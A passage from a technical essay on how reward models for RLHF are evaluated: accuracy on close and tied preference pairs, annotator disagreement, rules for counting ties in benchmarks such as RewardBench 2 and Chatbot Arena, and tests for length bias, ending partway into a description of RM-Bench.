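A test without human labels gives more direct evidence that reward models can struggle to tell apart two answers from the same language model, even when one is definitely wrong. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) had one language model answer each prompt 32 times, then paired correct answers with incorrect ones. The prompts came from benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding, general knowledge and instruction following, where an answer key or a program can check the answers. Annotator disagreement plays no role in this test, yet the reward models' average accuracy ranged from only 56% to 69%. The best model, Athene-RM-70B,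 scored 79% on competition mathematics and 59% on graduate-level science questions.

These results don't apply directly to Llama 2, because spotting an error in a proof is a different skill from noticing which of two emails is slightly friendlier. But they do show that people's difficulty in judging close pairs isn't the only reason reward models get them wrong.

The third possible cause is that annotators use different criteria for clear and close pairs. Llama 2's safety data support this, because Meta also recorded whether each answer was safe:

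| Type of safety pair | Share of safety data | Safety model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer safe, rejected answer unsafe | 18% | 94.3% |
| Both answers safe | 47% | 56.9% |
| Both answers unsafe | 35% | 59.9% |

The model is excellent at telling safe answers from unsafe ones and only a little better than chance at everything else. Its accuracy on safe-versus-unsafe pairs is exactly the same as its accuracy on "significantly better" pairs. That may be a coincidence, but the two sets may also largely overlap, since an annotator working on safety would probably call a safe answer significantly better than an unsafe one. If they do, much of the decline in the safety row occurs because the task changes from identifying the safe answer in the clear pairs to choosing the better of two safe answers in many of the close pairs.

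Touvron and colleagues also report that adding 10% helpfulness data to the safety model's training was especially useful for pairs in which both answers were safe. Annotators apparently fall back on helpfulness when safety doesn't separate two answers.

Meta also discarded every pair in which the annotator had chosen an unsafe answer over a safe one, reasoning that people should prefer the safer answer. This removed the most obvious labelling mistakes from the safe-versus-unsafe pairs but left mistakes on the other pairs in the test. The slope in the safety row is therefore probably somewhat steeper than it would be if all the labels were equally noisy.

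GPT-4's results suggest that agreement with helpfulness labels also depends on the annotators' criteria. When prompted simply to choose the best answer, GPT-4 agreed with 58.6% of Meta's helpfulness labels, while Meta's much smaller helpfulness model agreed with 63.2%. GPT-4 was the more capable language model, so its lower score more likely reflects unfamiliarity with what Meta's annotators valued than failure to understand the answers. Touvron and colleagues do not divide GPT-4's score by strength of preference, so it is unclear whether GPT-4 did worse than Meta's model on clear pairs, where a different criterion would be most visible.

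All three causes probably contribute. Label noise could account for the entire decline, but only if annotators disagreed on "slightly better" pairs more than seems likely, and the safety data show that the kind of comparison also changes with the rating. A second, independent label on a few hundred pairs per rating would have narrowed down the explanation considerably.

### Strength ratings in later datasets

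Several public datasets now include the data needed to build a table like Meta's. HelpSteer3-Preference and an earlier NVIDIA dataset, HelpSteer2, have several ratings per pair. MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 pairs, has four annotations per pair and records whether each preference was clear or slight. So far, researchers have mainly used these datasets for training. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained reward models on HelpSteer3-Preference but tested them on other benchmarks, including RM-Bench.

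The strength ratings needed for such a table are themselves noisy. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It was 0.268 on MultiPref and 0.389 on HelpSteer2, both low.

In HelpSteer2, annotators gave each answer an overall score. Zhang and colleagues took the difference between two answers' scores as the strength of preference, counting 1 as slight and 2 or more as significant. A one-point change in either score can therefore turn a slight preference into a tie or a significant preference. Such changes are probably common, since *Poolwise* (2026) compares each HelpSteer2 annotator's helpfulness ratings with the other annotators' and finds a reliability of 0.62, where 1 would mean perfect consistency.

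Filtering can make published agreement figures look much better than this. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), where annotators compared the two answers directly, agreement on the raw ratings was 0.489. Wang and colleagues report 0.878 for the same dataset after processing and 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference. Both higher figures come from filtered data, so they don't show how often a single annotator errs.

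Filtering also removes the pairs that matter most for measuring accuracy by strength of preference. HelpSteer2-Preference excludes pairs whose average rating is close to zero because they might add noise to training. This is sensible for training data, but a test built from the remaining pairs has few of the closest ones, so a reward model will look more accurate on weak preferences than it would on unfiltered comparisons.

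Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference also favoured the second answer more often than the first, especially when they rated one answer only "slightly better". If position was unrelated to quality, this position bias is some of the most direct evidence that irrelevant factors influence labels on close pairs. But Wang and colleagues note that better language models may have happened to supply more of the answers in one position in their data.

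If stated strength is unreliable, the split of votes might be a better way to sort pairs. Kaufmann and colleagues compared the two on MultiPref by training reward models to give larger score gaps to stronger preferences. Measuring strength by agreement among the four annotators raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over ordinary training. Using the annotators' stated strength raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the method needs pairs with different strength labels, and the clear and slight labels were unevenly distributed. Still, it is a reason to sort test pairs by votes as well as by stated strength when a dataset has both.

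Preference strength can also correlate with the type of prompt. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the vendor whose annotators' ratings clustered near the middle of the scale handled the multilingual prompts. The pairs rated "slightly better" would therefore include a disproportionate share of multilingual pairs, and a reward model that is weak in Korean would seem to be weak on close pairs.

The instructions to annotators also differed between subsets. Wang and colleagues asked annotators to penalise answers in the wrong language for multilingual prompts, and to check comments and coding style for code. A clear winner in the multilingual subset may therefore be just the answer written in the user's language. One remedy is to calculate accuracy by rating within each subset, then average the subsets with the same weights at every rating.

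### Similar answers in Chatbot Arena

Frick and colleagues' human comparisons help check whether any set of similar answers is hard for reward models, as Meta's result might suggest. They took 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. The answers came from 20 leading models. They report reward models' accuracy overall and on a subset of "similar" responses.

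Reward models are almost as accurate on the similar pairs as on all pairs. Across the 13 models, accuracy falls by about half a percentage point on average, and four models do slightly better on the similar pairs. The largest fall is 2 points, for InternLM2-20B-Reward. Athene-RM-70B scores 66.6% on all pairs and 65.8% on similar ones. In Llama 2's helpfulness row, by comparison, accuracy drops by 26 points from the clearest pairs to the closest.

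Frick and colleagues do not define "similar", so the result is hard to interpret. If it refers to wording or content, the subset has little to do with preference strength and could include pairs like the one about Schrödinger's cat. The voting rules may also matter. Arena users could vote for a tie, and Frick and colleagues excluded those votes when calculating accuracy. Meta's annotators could not vote for a tie, so the pairs they were undecided about stayed in the test, labelled "negligibly better / unsure".

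In the same comparison, a baseline that always prefers the longer answer scores 59.8% overall and 61.3% on similar pairs, where it beats 8 of the 13 reward models. A model could therefore do reasonably well on similar pairs without making fine judgements of quality.

### Pairs that a second procedure calls tied

Another way to find close pairs is to break the judgement into smaller questions and check whether the results favour one answer. *SESSE* (Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef, 2026) did this on pairs from RewardBench, using language models as judges that read both answers and name the better one.

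Each judge first compared 1,985 pairs in the ordinary way. Lee and colleagues collected its mistakes and had it write questions that might have prevented them, in the form "if this condition holds, which response better satisfies this property?" They grouped the questions into 25 clusters. For each new pair, the judge picked the relevant clusters and answered their questions with A, B or "not applicable". The response with more votes won, and equal votes counted as a tie.

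Lee and colleagues then went back to the judge's ordinary verdicts on 1,000 held-out pairs and calculated accuracy separately for tied and untied pairs. Wilson's formula for a 95% confidence interval, which suits small samples, gives the ranges in the last column:

| Judge | Accuracy on untied pairs | Accuracy on tied pairs | Tied pairs (approx.) | 95% interval for tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
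| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.5% | 69.5% | 35 | 53–82% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.0% | 67.9% | 26 | 49–83% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 69.8% | 66.7% | 213 | 60–73% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy is 25 points lower on the tied pairs. The decline is almost certainly real, since even the top of the interval is far below 94.5%, but it could be anything from roughly 12 to 41 points. The published figure also doesn't quite match a whole number of correct verdicts out of 35, since 24 would give 68.6% and 25 would give 71.4%. The 3-point difference for Qwen2-VL-7B could easily be due to chance.

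Lee and colleagues attribute the stronger judge's ties to real ambiguity in the pairs, and the weaker judge's frequent ties to its own limitations. Both readings are plausible, but the same model produced the ties and the verdicts, so a tie measures that model's uncertainty. A pair that is hard for Gemini will tend to produce both an even vote and an unreliable verdict, even if people would find the choice easy. The test is therefore more like sorting pairs by a reward model's own score gap than by human preference.

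They also examined the pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Flash's ordinary verdict and its vote disagreed. They classed 48% of these as equivalent in meaning, because the judge answered "not applicable" to most questions. A separate measure of text similarity averaged 0.75 for these pairs and 0.69 for the whole dataset, which supports the classification only weakly. Human raters who could declare a tie would settle whether the pairs are equivalent, and there are few enough pairs to rate in an afternoon.

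### How precise a slice is

Dividing a test set leaves fewer pairs in each slice, and the uncertainty grows faster than people tend to expect. For a measured accuracy $m$ on $n$ independent pairs, the usual approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$m \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}}.$$

Take the safety model's 55.3% on its closest pairs and suppose the slice had 150 of them. The square root is $\sqrt{0.553 \times 0.447/150} = 0.041$, so the margin is 8 points and the interval runs from 47.3% to 63.3%. The model could be slightly worse than a coin flip or clearly better. Other slice sizes give:

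| Pairs in the slice | Interval around 55.3% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 45.6–65.0% |
| 150 | 47.3–63.3% |
| 200 | 48.4–62.2% |
| 1,000 | 52.2–58.4% |

The difference between two slices is less certain than either score alone, because both scores have sampling error. Llama 2's safety model scored 10.4 points higher on "slightly better" pairs than on "negligibly better" ones. With 150 pairs in each slice, the 95% confidence interval for that difference would run from about −0.6 to 21.4 points, so even a gap that large could be due to chance. Meta's held-out sets were probably large enough to avoid this problem, but slices of 100 or 200 pairs are common when researchers divide a benchmark by both topic and strength of preference.

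Comparing two models on one slice is easier because both judge the same pairs, so only the pairs that exactly one model gets right affect the comparison. Suppose there are 30 such pairs out of 150, and the first model is right on 20 of them. Its accuracy is 6.7 points higher than the second model's, but two equally accurate models would produce a split at least this uneven about 10% of the time.

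The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent, which often isn't true. Frick and colleagues drew five pairs from each prompt in their tests with checkable answers. A reward model that misinterprets a question may get all five wrong, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of pairs. Resampling whole prompts, with all their pairs, gives a more accurate interval. Labels from the same annotator may not be independent either. If three people produced most of the "slightly better" labels, the accuracy on those labels depends heavily on how well the model matches those three.

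## Tests with tied or equally good answers

Meta's annotators had to pick a winner even when they saw no difference between two answers. Allowing ties removes these arbitrary labels, but a tie can cover several quite different situations.

### What a tie label can mean

Two tied answers may both be good, like "red" and "green" as colours of the rainbow, or both bad. BigCodeArena, a website where people compare programs from two language models, has separate votes for "Tie" and "Both Bad". Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, drops both kinds of vote when estimating how often one model beats another. The difference between good and bad ties matters more for reward models, which should score two working programs high and two broken ones low.

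An annotator may also choose a tie out of uncertainty. Someone who can't follow either of two proofs may call them equal even though one is wrong. Other ties come from averaging opposed ratings, although no annotator thought the answers were equal.

Ties also depend on what raters are shown. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for reward models that score generated videos. The researchers replaced some of the motion in each video and asked raters to compare the visual quality of the two versions. When raters saw whole videos, they named a winner in 20 pairs and preferred the original in 17 of them. When they saw single frames, they judged 41 of 45 pairs equal. The worse motion had apparently influenced how they judged visual quality.

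One tie vote could come from two good answers, two bad ones or an unsure annotator. Several votes on the same pair help to show whether annotators agree. Four tie votes suggest a shared judgement, while two strong votes for each answer show that the annotators disagree.

### How reward models score split votes

Annotators often disagree about which response is better. Zhang and colleagues call a pair "diverging" if annotators disagreed about the winner and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. They found that 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. Annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

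They then trained reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. The table gives the average win probability that each model's scores imply for the higher-scoring answer. "Agreed preference" means that no annotator rejected the majority's choice, and "agreed tie" means that most annotators chose a tie.

| Reward model | Test data | Agreed preference | Agreed tie |
|---|---|---|---|
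| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | MultiPref | 84% | 76% |
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | MultiPref | 79% | 66% |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | MultiPref | 67% | 58% |
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | HelpSteer2 | 75% | 67% |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | HelpSteer2 | 72% | 63% |

Skywork, a publicly available reward model, is almost as confident about pairs that annotators agree are tied as about pairs where they agree on the better answer. The confidence figures slightly exaggerate the problem because they always refer to the answer the model favours, so even tiny random score gaps would push the average above 50%. Training on every annotator's vote makes the models less confident about both kinds of pair.

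Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, which run from 1 to 5. The average gap between its scores for two answers was 1.57 when people agreed on which was better and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. The gap was 1.22 when people disagreed, rising to 1.34 when some significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other. The gap for these most divisive pairs was therefore closer to the gap for agreed preferences than to the gap for ties.

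A small score gap is thus a poor sign of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen strongly split pair has a smaller score gap than a randomly chosen pair from the rest. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.400 and 0.494 on MultiPref, where guessing would give 0.5, so strongly split pairs tended to have slightly larger gaps than the others. One plausible reason is that answers of very different lengths can both divide people and receive very different scores. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined.

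An alternative reward model predicts an average and a variance for each answer's reward. It treats the difference between two rewards as a random quantity that varies between annotators. A difference smaller than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, and one of at least 1.5 counts as a significant preference. Training matches the predicted shares of these labels to the annotators' votes.

Suppose two answers have the same average reward. If the difference between their rewards has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of annotators will choose a tie and almost none will significantly prefer either answer. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts 13% ties and 62% significant preferences, split evenly between the two answers. A Bradley–Terry model would give a score gap of zero in both cases.

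This model reached an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, with about the same pairwise accuracy as an ordinary reward model. Its AUROC on MultiPref was about 0.16 higher than that of Zhang and colleagues' own majority-label model and 0.12 higher than Skywork's, which is a real but modest improvement. Given one strongly split pair and one other pair from MultiPref, the model would still rank them in the wrong order 38% of the time.

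Winner labels alone are not enough to learn these variances. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that doubling every average and every standard deviation leaves all the win probabilities unchanged. Zhang and colleagues' fixed thresholds avoid this problem because doubling changes the predicted share of ties, which would fall from 68% to 38% in the first example above.

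Fang and colleagues instead add labels for whether each answer exceeds a low and a high quality threshold. If the thresholds are −1 and 1, an answer with an 84% chance of exceeding the first and a 16% chance of exceeding the second must have an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the chances are 60% and 40%, the average is still 0 but the standard deviation is about 4. However, they take these labels from another reward model or a language-model judge, so the learned variance may not match how much people disagree.

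Language models that judge pairs directly are better at recognising ties that annotators agree on than at recognising disagreements between annotators. Zhang and colleagues tested a judge on MultiPref and found that it named a winner in 73.1% of pairs where annotators agreed on a preference, 42.6% where they agreed on a tie, and 76.0% where they were strongly split. When annotators disagreed about whether a model should have refused a request, the judge preferred the compliant answer in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%.

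A reward model shouldn't necessarily score two answers as tied whenever people disagree about which is better. If three people in four prefer one answer, a Bradley–Terry model should give that answer a higher score. A test that accepted only ties would penalise the model for correctly predicting the majority's preference. Zhang and colleagues accept either a tie or a smaller gap between the scores as a good response to disagreement.

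### Ties in Chatbot Arena votes

Chatbot Arena votes show how often ties occur in ordinary use. In January 2026, Lee analysed pairs of language models with at least 200 decisive votes, meaning votes that picked a winner. The median tie rate was 11.4%, and a tenth of the pairs had rates above 22.9%. Among closely matched pairs, in which the leading model won at most 60% of the decisive votes, the median was 21.1%.

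These rates are for pairs of models, so they don't show how close any two answers were. Two equally capable models can still give a user one good answer and one bad one. Arena data also can't show whether a tie is a judgement other users would share or just one user's indecision, because each pair of answers gets a single vote and the same prompt almost never appears twice for the same two models.

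Dropping ties makes differences between models look larger. If a share $t$ of votes are ties and the leader wins a share $0.5+\delta$ of the rest, counting each tie as half a win for both models gives the leader

$$(1-t)(0.5+\delta)+\frac{t}{2} = 0.5+(1-t)\delta.$$

When 21.1% of votes are ties and each tie counts as half a win for each model, a 60–40 lead shrinks to about 58–42. Lee ranked the Arena model pairs by the size of the lead. At the 10th percentile, the leader's winning share was 13.3 points above 50% with ties excluded and 10.5 points with half credit. The number of votes needed to detect a lead is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so half credit raises that number by about 60%.

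Dropping ties causes a different problem in tests of reward models. Frick and colleagues' accuracy figures leave out the pairs on which a good reward model should have a small score gap, so large, arbitrary gaps on those pairs don't lower a model's accuracy.

### The Ties subset of RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 includes a subset designed to detect such gaps. Malik and colleagues used AI models to help write 102 prompts that each have several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Each prompt has right and wrong answers that they checked by hand. Because the designers decided which answers were right, there are no split votes or unsure annotators to interpret.

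A reward model has to meet two conditions on each prompt. For accuracy, every right answer must score higher than every wrong one. For margin, the gap between the lowest right answer and the highest wrong one must be larger than the spread among the right answers:

$$\min(\text{right})-\max(\text{wrong}) > \max(\text{right})-\min(\text{right}).$$

The subset score is 60% accuracy and 40% margin. Here is how three imaginary models would do on the rainbow prompt:

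| | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (right) | 5.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Green (right) | 4.2 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Violet (right) | 3.9 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Brown (wrong) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Grey (wrong) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Lowest right minus highest wrong | 1.9 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Spread of right answers | 1.1 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Prompt score | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

Model D scores the correct answers above the wrong ones but loses the margin credit because it scores red so far above violet. Model C also scores red higher but gets full credit, so a model can get a perfect score on this subset without scoring equally good answers equally.

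Among the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues listed in 2025, LMUnit-llama3.1-70b, a language model that acts as a judge, had the best Ties score, 90.6%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest total on the benchmark, 84.1%, but ranked tenth on Ties with 81.2%. Training data can make a large difference to Ties scores. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 62.4% with one preference dataset, 56.0% with another and 87.6% with both.

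In June 2026, Viswanathan and colleagues tested four reward models from 2024 and 2025 on the subset. Skywork V1 scored 80.2%, Skywork V2 71.4%, GRM 67.7% and ArmoRM 49.4%. Each figure has an uncertainty of about 3 points because the subset has only 102 prompts. A difference of 1 or 2 points between leading models is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

Malik and colleagues describe the total score as an unweighted average of six domains, which gives the Ties subset a weight of one sixth, but Viswanathan and colleagues put it at one sixteenth. The published scores support one sixth. One of Malik and colleagues' models scored 49.1% on Ties and averaged 64.5% on the other five domains. A weight of one sixth gives its published total of 62.0%, while one sixteenth would give 63.6%. The one-sixteenth figure may be a misprint, or it may refer to the subset's share of the prompts, which is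 about one in 18.

### Measured specificity

Viswanathan and colleagues compared the answers to each Ties prompt in pairs to measure how differently reward models score equally good answers. They treated all right answers as equally good and all wrong answers as equally bad. They calculated discriminative ability from pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and specificity from the other pairs. Two scores counted as equal if they differed by no more than 10% of the spread of scores on that prompt.

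They also tested a way to make scores coarser. It runs the reward model four times on each answer, with a random 2% of the network's units switched off, and uses the variation between runs to estimate the uncertainty in each score. It then groups answers whose scores are probably close and replaces each score with the rank of its group. The table gives the results before and after this clustering:

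| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | RewardBench 2 Ties score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% | 80.2% → 69.8% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% | 71.4% → 56.7% |
| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% | 67.7% → 45.1% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% | 49.4% → 43.7% |

Before clustering, all four models distinguish right answers from wrong ones very well, but they give clearly different scores to the two answers in more than half of the supposedly equal pairs.

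Clustering raises specificity for every model but lowers other scores by amounts that vary a lot. GRM gains 37 points of specificity and loses 14 points of discriminative ability. Its Ties score falls even further, because a prompt fails if even one wrong answer is grouped with a right one. GRM passes the accuracy condition on 35.3% of prompts, down from 83.3%.

The margin results after clustering are hard to accept as reported. As Viswanathan and colleagues describe the margin condition, a prompt that fails on accuracy cannot pass on margin, yet clustered GRM passes accuracy on 35.3% of prompts and margin on 59.8%. Their calculation probably counts equality as a pass. If clustering puts all the right answers and the best wrong one in the same group, both sides of the inequality are zero. Under the strict rule, GRM's margin result could be at most 35.3%, lower than the 44.1% before clustering,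 so the reported improvement is not good evidence that clustering helps with margins.

#### Are all the right answers equally good?

Viswanathan and colleagues give the example of a request to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Skywork V1 scores Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, at −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, at −19.3. Both answers are correct, but someone asking this may well have the singles in mind and find Djokovic the more useful answer.

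Viswanathan and colleagues argue that people's average preferences among such answers should usually be equal, and that any remaining preference comes from personal context, subjective interpretation or bias. This claim seems too strong. If most careful readers prefer the singles champion, a reward model should score Djokovic somewhat higher, but the specificity measure would count that as an error. A few dozen human comparisons among the correct answers, with ties allowed, would show how often this happens.

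The assumption doesn't justify all of the model's scores, however. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, gets −18.8, slightly higher than Farah, a right one. The 18-point gap between the two right answers is also far larger than the gap between Farah and either of the two wrong answers.

Treating all wrong answers as equally bad is harder to defend. "Pink" is a better attempt at a rainbow colour than "Tuesday", so a reward model that scores it higher is arguably correct. Reporting specificity separately for right and wrong answers would remove this problem. The right answers may also still differ in some surface cues, which tests with controlled length and formatting address more directly.

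#### How close is close enough?

Specificity also depends on the tolerance. Because Viswanathan and colleagues set it relative to the spread of scores on each prompt, adding one answer can change the result for all the others. Model C in the rainbow example has scores from 1.5 to 5.0, so a tolerance of 10% of the range is 0.35. Only one of the three pairs of right answers, green and violet, counts as equal. If the test included another wrong answer with a score of −10, the tolerance would rise to 1.5 and all three pairs would count as equal, with no change in the model's scores for the right answers.

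Viswanathan and colleagues chose a 10% tolerance because it gave the unclustered scores their best results in most settings. This is fair to the baseline, but the figures depend on one tolerance and one set of prompts. Plotting discriminative ability and specificity over a range of tolerances would be more informative. The researchers also point out that reinforcement learning can respond to score differences of any size, so a gap within the tolerance may still affect a policy.

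### When the model's own scores tie

Some reward models give two answers the same score, so a test also needs a rule for counting those pairs. Let $t$ be the share of pairs with tied scores and $d$ the accuracy on the remaining pairs. Dropping the ties gives an accuracy of $d$, counting them as wrong gives $(1-t)d$, and counting them as half right gives $(1-t)d + t/2$.

*IsoVRBench* shows how much the rule can matter. It contains 8,000 pairs in which one video is worse because Li and colleagues altered it or used a weaker generator. Their main results count tied scores as wrong, and an appendix drops them. Adding half of each model's tie rate to the main result gives the approximate half-credit column:

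| Video reward model | Tied scores | Counted as wrong | Half credit | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 0% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.6% |
| PickScore | 0% | 69.7% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| VideoScore v1 | 7% | 66.2% | 69.7% | 70.3% |
| VisionReward | 21% | 58.0% | 68.5% | 71.3% |
| VideoScore2 | 27% | 47.9% | 61.4% | 64.8% |
| LiFT | 61% | 19.5% | 50.0% | 50.7% |

VisionReward ranks seventh of nine models when ties count as wrong and second when ties are excluded. Excluding ties also moves PickScore from second to fifth, though its own accuracy doesn't change. If ties earned half credit, VisionReward would rank about sixth. LiFT scores far below chance when ties count as wrong because it rarely picks a winner, and its picks are about as accurate as chance.

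Li and colleagues count ties as wrong because people can see the difference between the videos, and human raters did agree with the intended winner on 347 of 360 pairs. Half credit is a better estimate of what would happen in Best-of-N, where the system has to return one answer and could break ties at random. Dropping ties is the riskiest choice for a ranking, since a model could reach 100% by scoring a few easy pairs correctly and tying the rest. When the two items in a pair really are equal, a tied score is correct.

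Tie rates often depend more on the scoring format than on the model's judgement. In *IsoVRBench*, PickScore and VideoReward each produced about 15,000 different scores, while LiFT produced ten. Li and colleagues also asked two general-purpose models to rate videos with a digit from 0 to 9. Qwen3-VL gave both videos the same digit in roughly half of the pairs, and GPT-4.1 did so in nearly a fifth. When the score was instead the average of all ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each, both tie rates fell below 1%.

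That average recovers real information, but it also lets very small differences in probability decide the winner, so two equally good videos that tied on digits would almost always get different scores. Malik and colleagues kept the coarse ratings for language-model judges on RewardBench 2 and gave partial credit for ties. A judge gets half a point if the correct answer shares the top rating with one other answer, and a quarter of a point if all four tie.

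Counting ties as wrong can also explain scores below chance. In *IRPM*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) train language models to critique a single answer and then score it. Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct matched only 32.8% of the human preferences in Frick and colleagues' Arena test, where guessing would give 50%, probably because the evaluation counted tied or unreadable scores as wrong. If the model was right at least half the time when it picked a winner, it must have failed to pick one on at least 34% of pairs.

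Song and colleagues' training method can treat ties in two ways. It draws several scores for each answer and compares every score for the preferred answer with every score for the rejected one. Suppose the preferred answer gets 8, 8 and 7 and the rejected one gets 8, 7 and 7. Of the nine comparisons, the preferred answer wins four, ties four and loses one. One version of the method counts only wins, giving 44%. Another applies the logistic function to each score difference, so a tie earns half a point, giving 58%. Whether the same scores look like a success or a failure therefore depends on how the method treats ties.

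## Accuracy when length and formatting are controlled

The simplest test for length bias uses an existing test set. A developer splits it into pairs where the preferred answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter, then measures accuracy on each group. A rule that always picked the longer answer would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second.

### Pairs won by the longer or the shorter answer

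Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, made this split on about 5,000 test pairs from Anthropic's public human comparisons. People had preferred the longer answer in 58% of them. The researchers trained reward models from two language models, with and without a correction for length:

| Reward model | All pairs | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred |
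|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2-9B, corrected | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

The ordinary Gemma model was 33 points more accurate when the longer answer had won than when the shorter one had, and it did slightly worse than chance on the latter. This gap is almost invisible in the overall figure, because the correction changed overall accuracy by less than one point.

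Zhao and colleagues first train an ordinary reward model, then train a small second network to predict that model's scores from answer length alone. They then continue training the reward model with the usual loss plus a penalty for any correlation between its scores and the second network's predictions. Two simpler corrections helped less. On pairs where the preferred answer was shorter, the Gemma model's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 51.8% with a fixed amount subtracted per unit of length, and to 56.7% with separate outputs for length and quality.

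Even a reward model with no length bias would be somewhat more accurate on pairs won by the longer answer than on pairs won by the shorter one. If every label is right, true quality differences are normally distributed, and the longer answer is better in 58% of pairs, then the average quality difference is slightly larger in the pairs won by longer answers. An unbiased model with an overall accuracy of about 70% would score roughly 72% on those pairs and 69% on the others. The ordinary models' accuracy gaps of 24 and 33 points are far too large to explain this way, but the corrected Gemma model's gap of 2.7 points is about what we would expect without bias.

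Label noise can have the opposite effect. If undecided annotators tend to pick the longer answer, arbitrary labels will be more common among pairs where the longer answer won, and an unbiased model would be less accurate on those pairs. Equal accuracy on pairs won by the longer answer and pairs won by the shorter one therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores length.

The corrected models lost 7 and 12 points of accuracy on pairs in which the preferred response was longer. Zhao and colleagues argue that the models did not lose ability, because part of the ordinary models' accuracy on these pairs came from length alone. The stable overall accuracy supports this argument, since a model that had become worse at judging quality would probably have lost more accuracy on these pairs than it gained elsewhere.

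### Adjusting for the size of the length difference

The split treats an answer that is one word longer the same as one that is 500 words longer. Regression uses the size of the difference. For each pair, let $\ell_c$ and $\ell_r$ be the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, and fit

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1(\ell_c-\ell_r).$$

The slope $\beta_1$ measures how much a length advantage helps, and $\sigma(\beta_0)$ is the predicted accuracy for two answers of equal length. With $\beta_0 = 0.6$ and $\beta_1 = 0.01$ per token (a word or part of a word), the model would be right on 65% of pairs when the answers are equally long, 83% when the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer, and 40% when it is 100 tokens shorter.

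In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) used this method to study social stereotypes. One test gives a reward model an opening sentence and two continuations. One continuation fits the opening but repeats a stereotype, and the other is unrelated to the opening. The stereotypical continuations averaged 8.4 words and the unrelated ones 6.6, so a model that only scored longer sentences higher could have appeared to reward coherence.

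Length had very little effect on the models' preferences. A Skywork reward model from 2024 preferred the coherent sentence in about 87% of pairs, both before and after adjusting for length. Ghazaryan and Dönmez also replaced each unrelated sentence with another unrelated one as long as the stereotypical sentence. All five models they examined closely kept the same preference, and it became slightly stronger.

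In another of their tests, a reward model should give the more pleasant of two situations the higher score. All five models favored longer descriptions, by 0.07 to 0.14 in log-odds per token. At those rates, ten extra tokens would turn an even choice into a 67% to 80% preference. Accuracy at equal length was still within 3 points of raw accuracy, because the more pleasant and less pleasant descriptions have almost the same average length and the preference helped about as often as it hurt. A test set balanced for length can therefore fail to reveal that a model favors long answers, unless someone also measures how its preference changes with length.

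The formula assumes that each extra token has the same effect, which may be wrong. In Zhao and colleagues' reward model, scores rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off. When a longer answer wins, the regression also can't separate the effect of its length from the effect of the useful detail it contains.

### RM-Bench: the same answers in three styles

RM-Bench controls for length and formatting by presenting the same right and wrong answers in different styles. It has 1,327 prompts in four domains. For chat prompts, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write a correct answer, then used a prompt full of examples of bad behaviour to make it insert factual errors. Human annotators checked both versions. For mathematics and code, they had GPT-4o answer each prompt several times and used an answer key or test program to find a right answer and a wrong one. The safety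 prompts include harmful requests, where the right answer is a refusal. They also include harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, and a refusal there counts as wrong.

GPT-4o then rewrote the answers. Its original answers are usually long and use Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text. For the second style, it removed the Markdown and kept the content. For the third, it summarised the plain version. Each prompt now has three right answers and three wrong ones, and every right answer can be compared with every wrong one:

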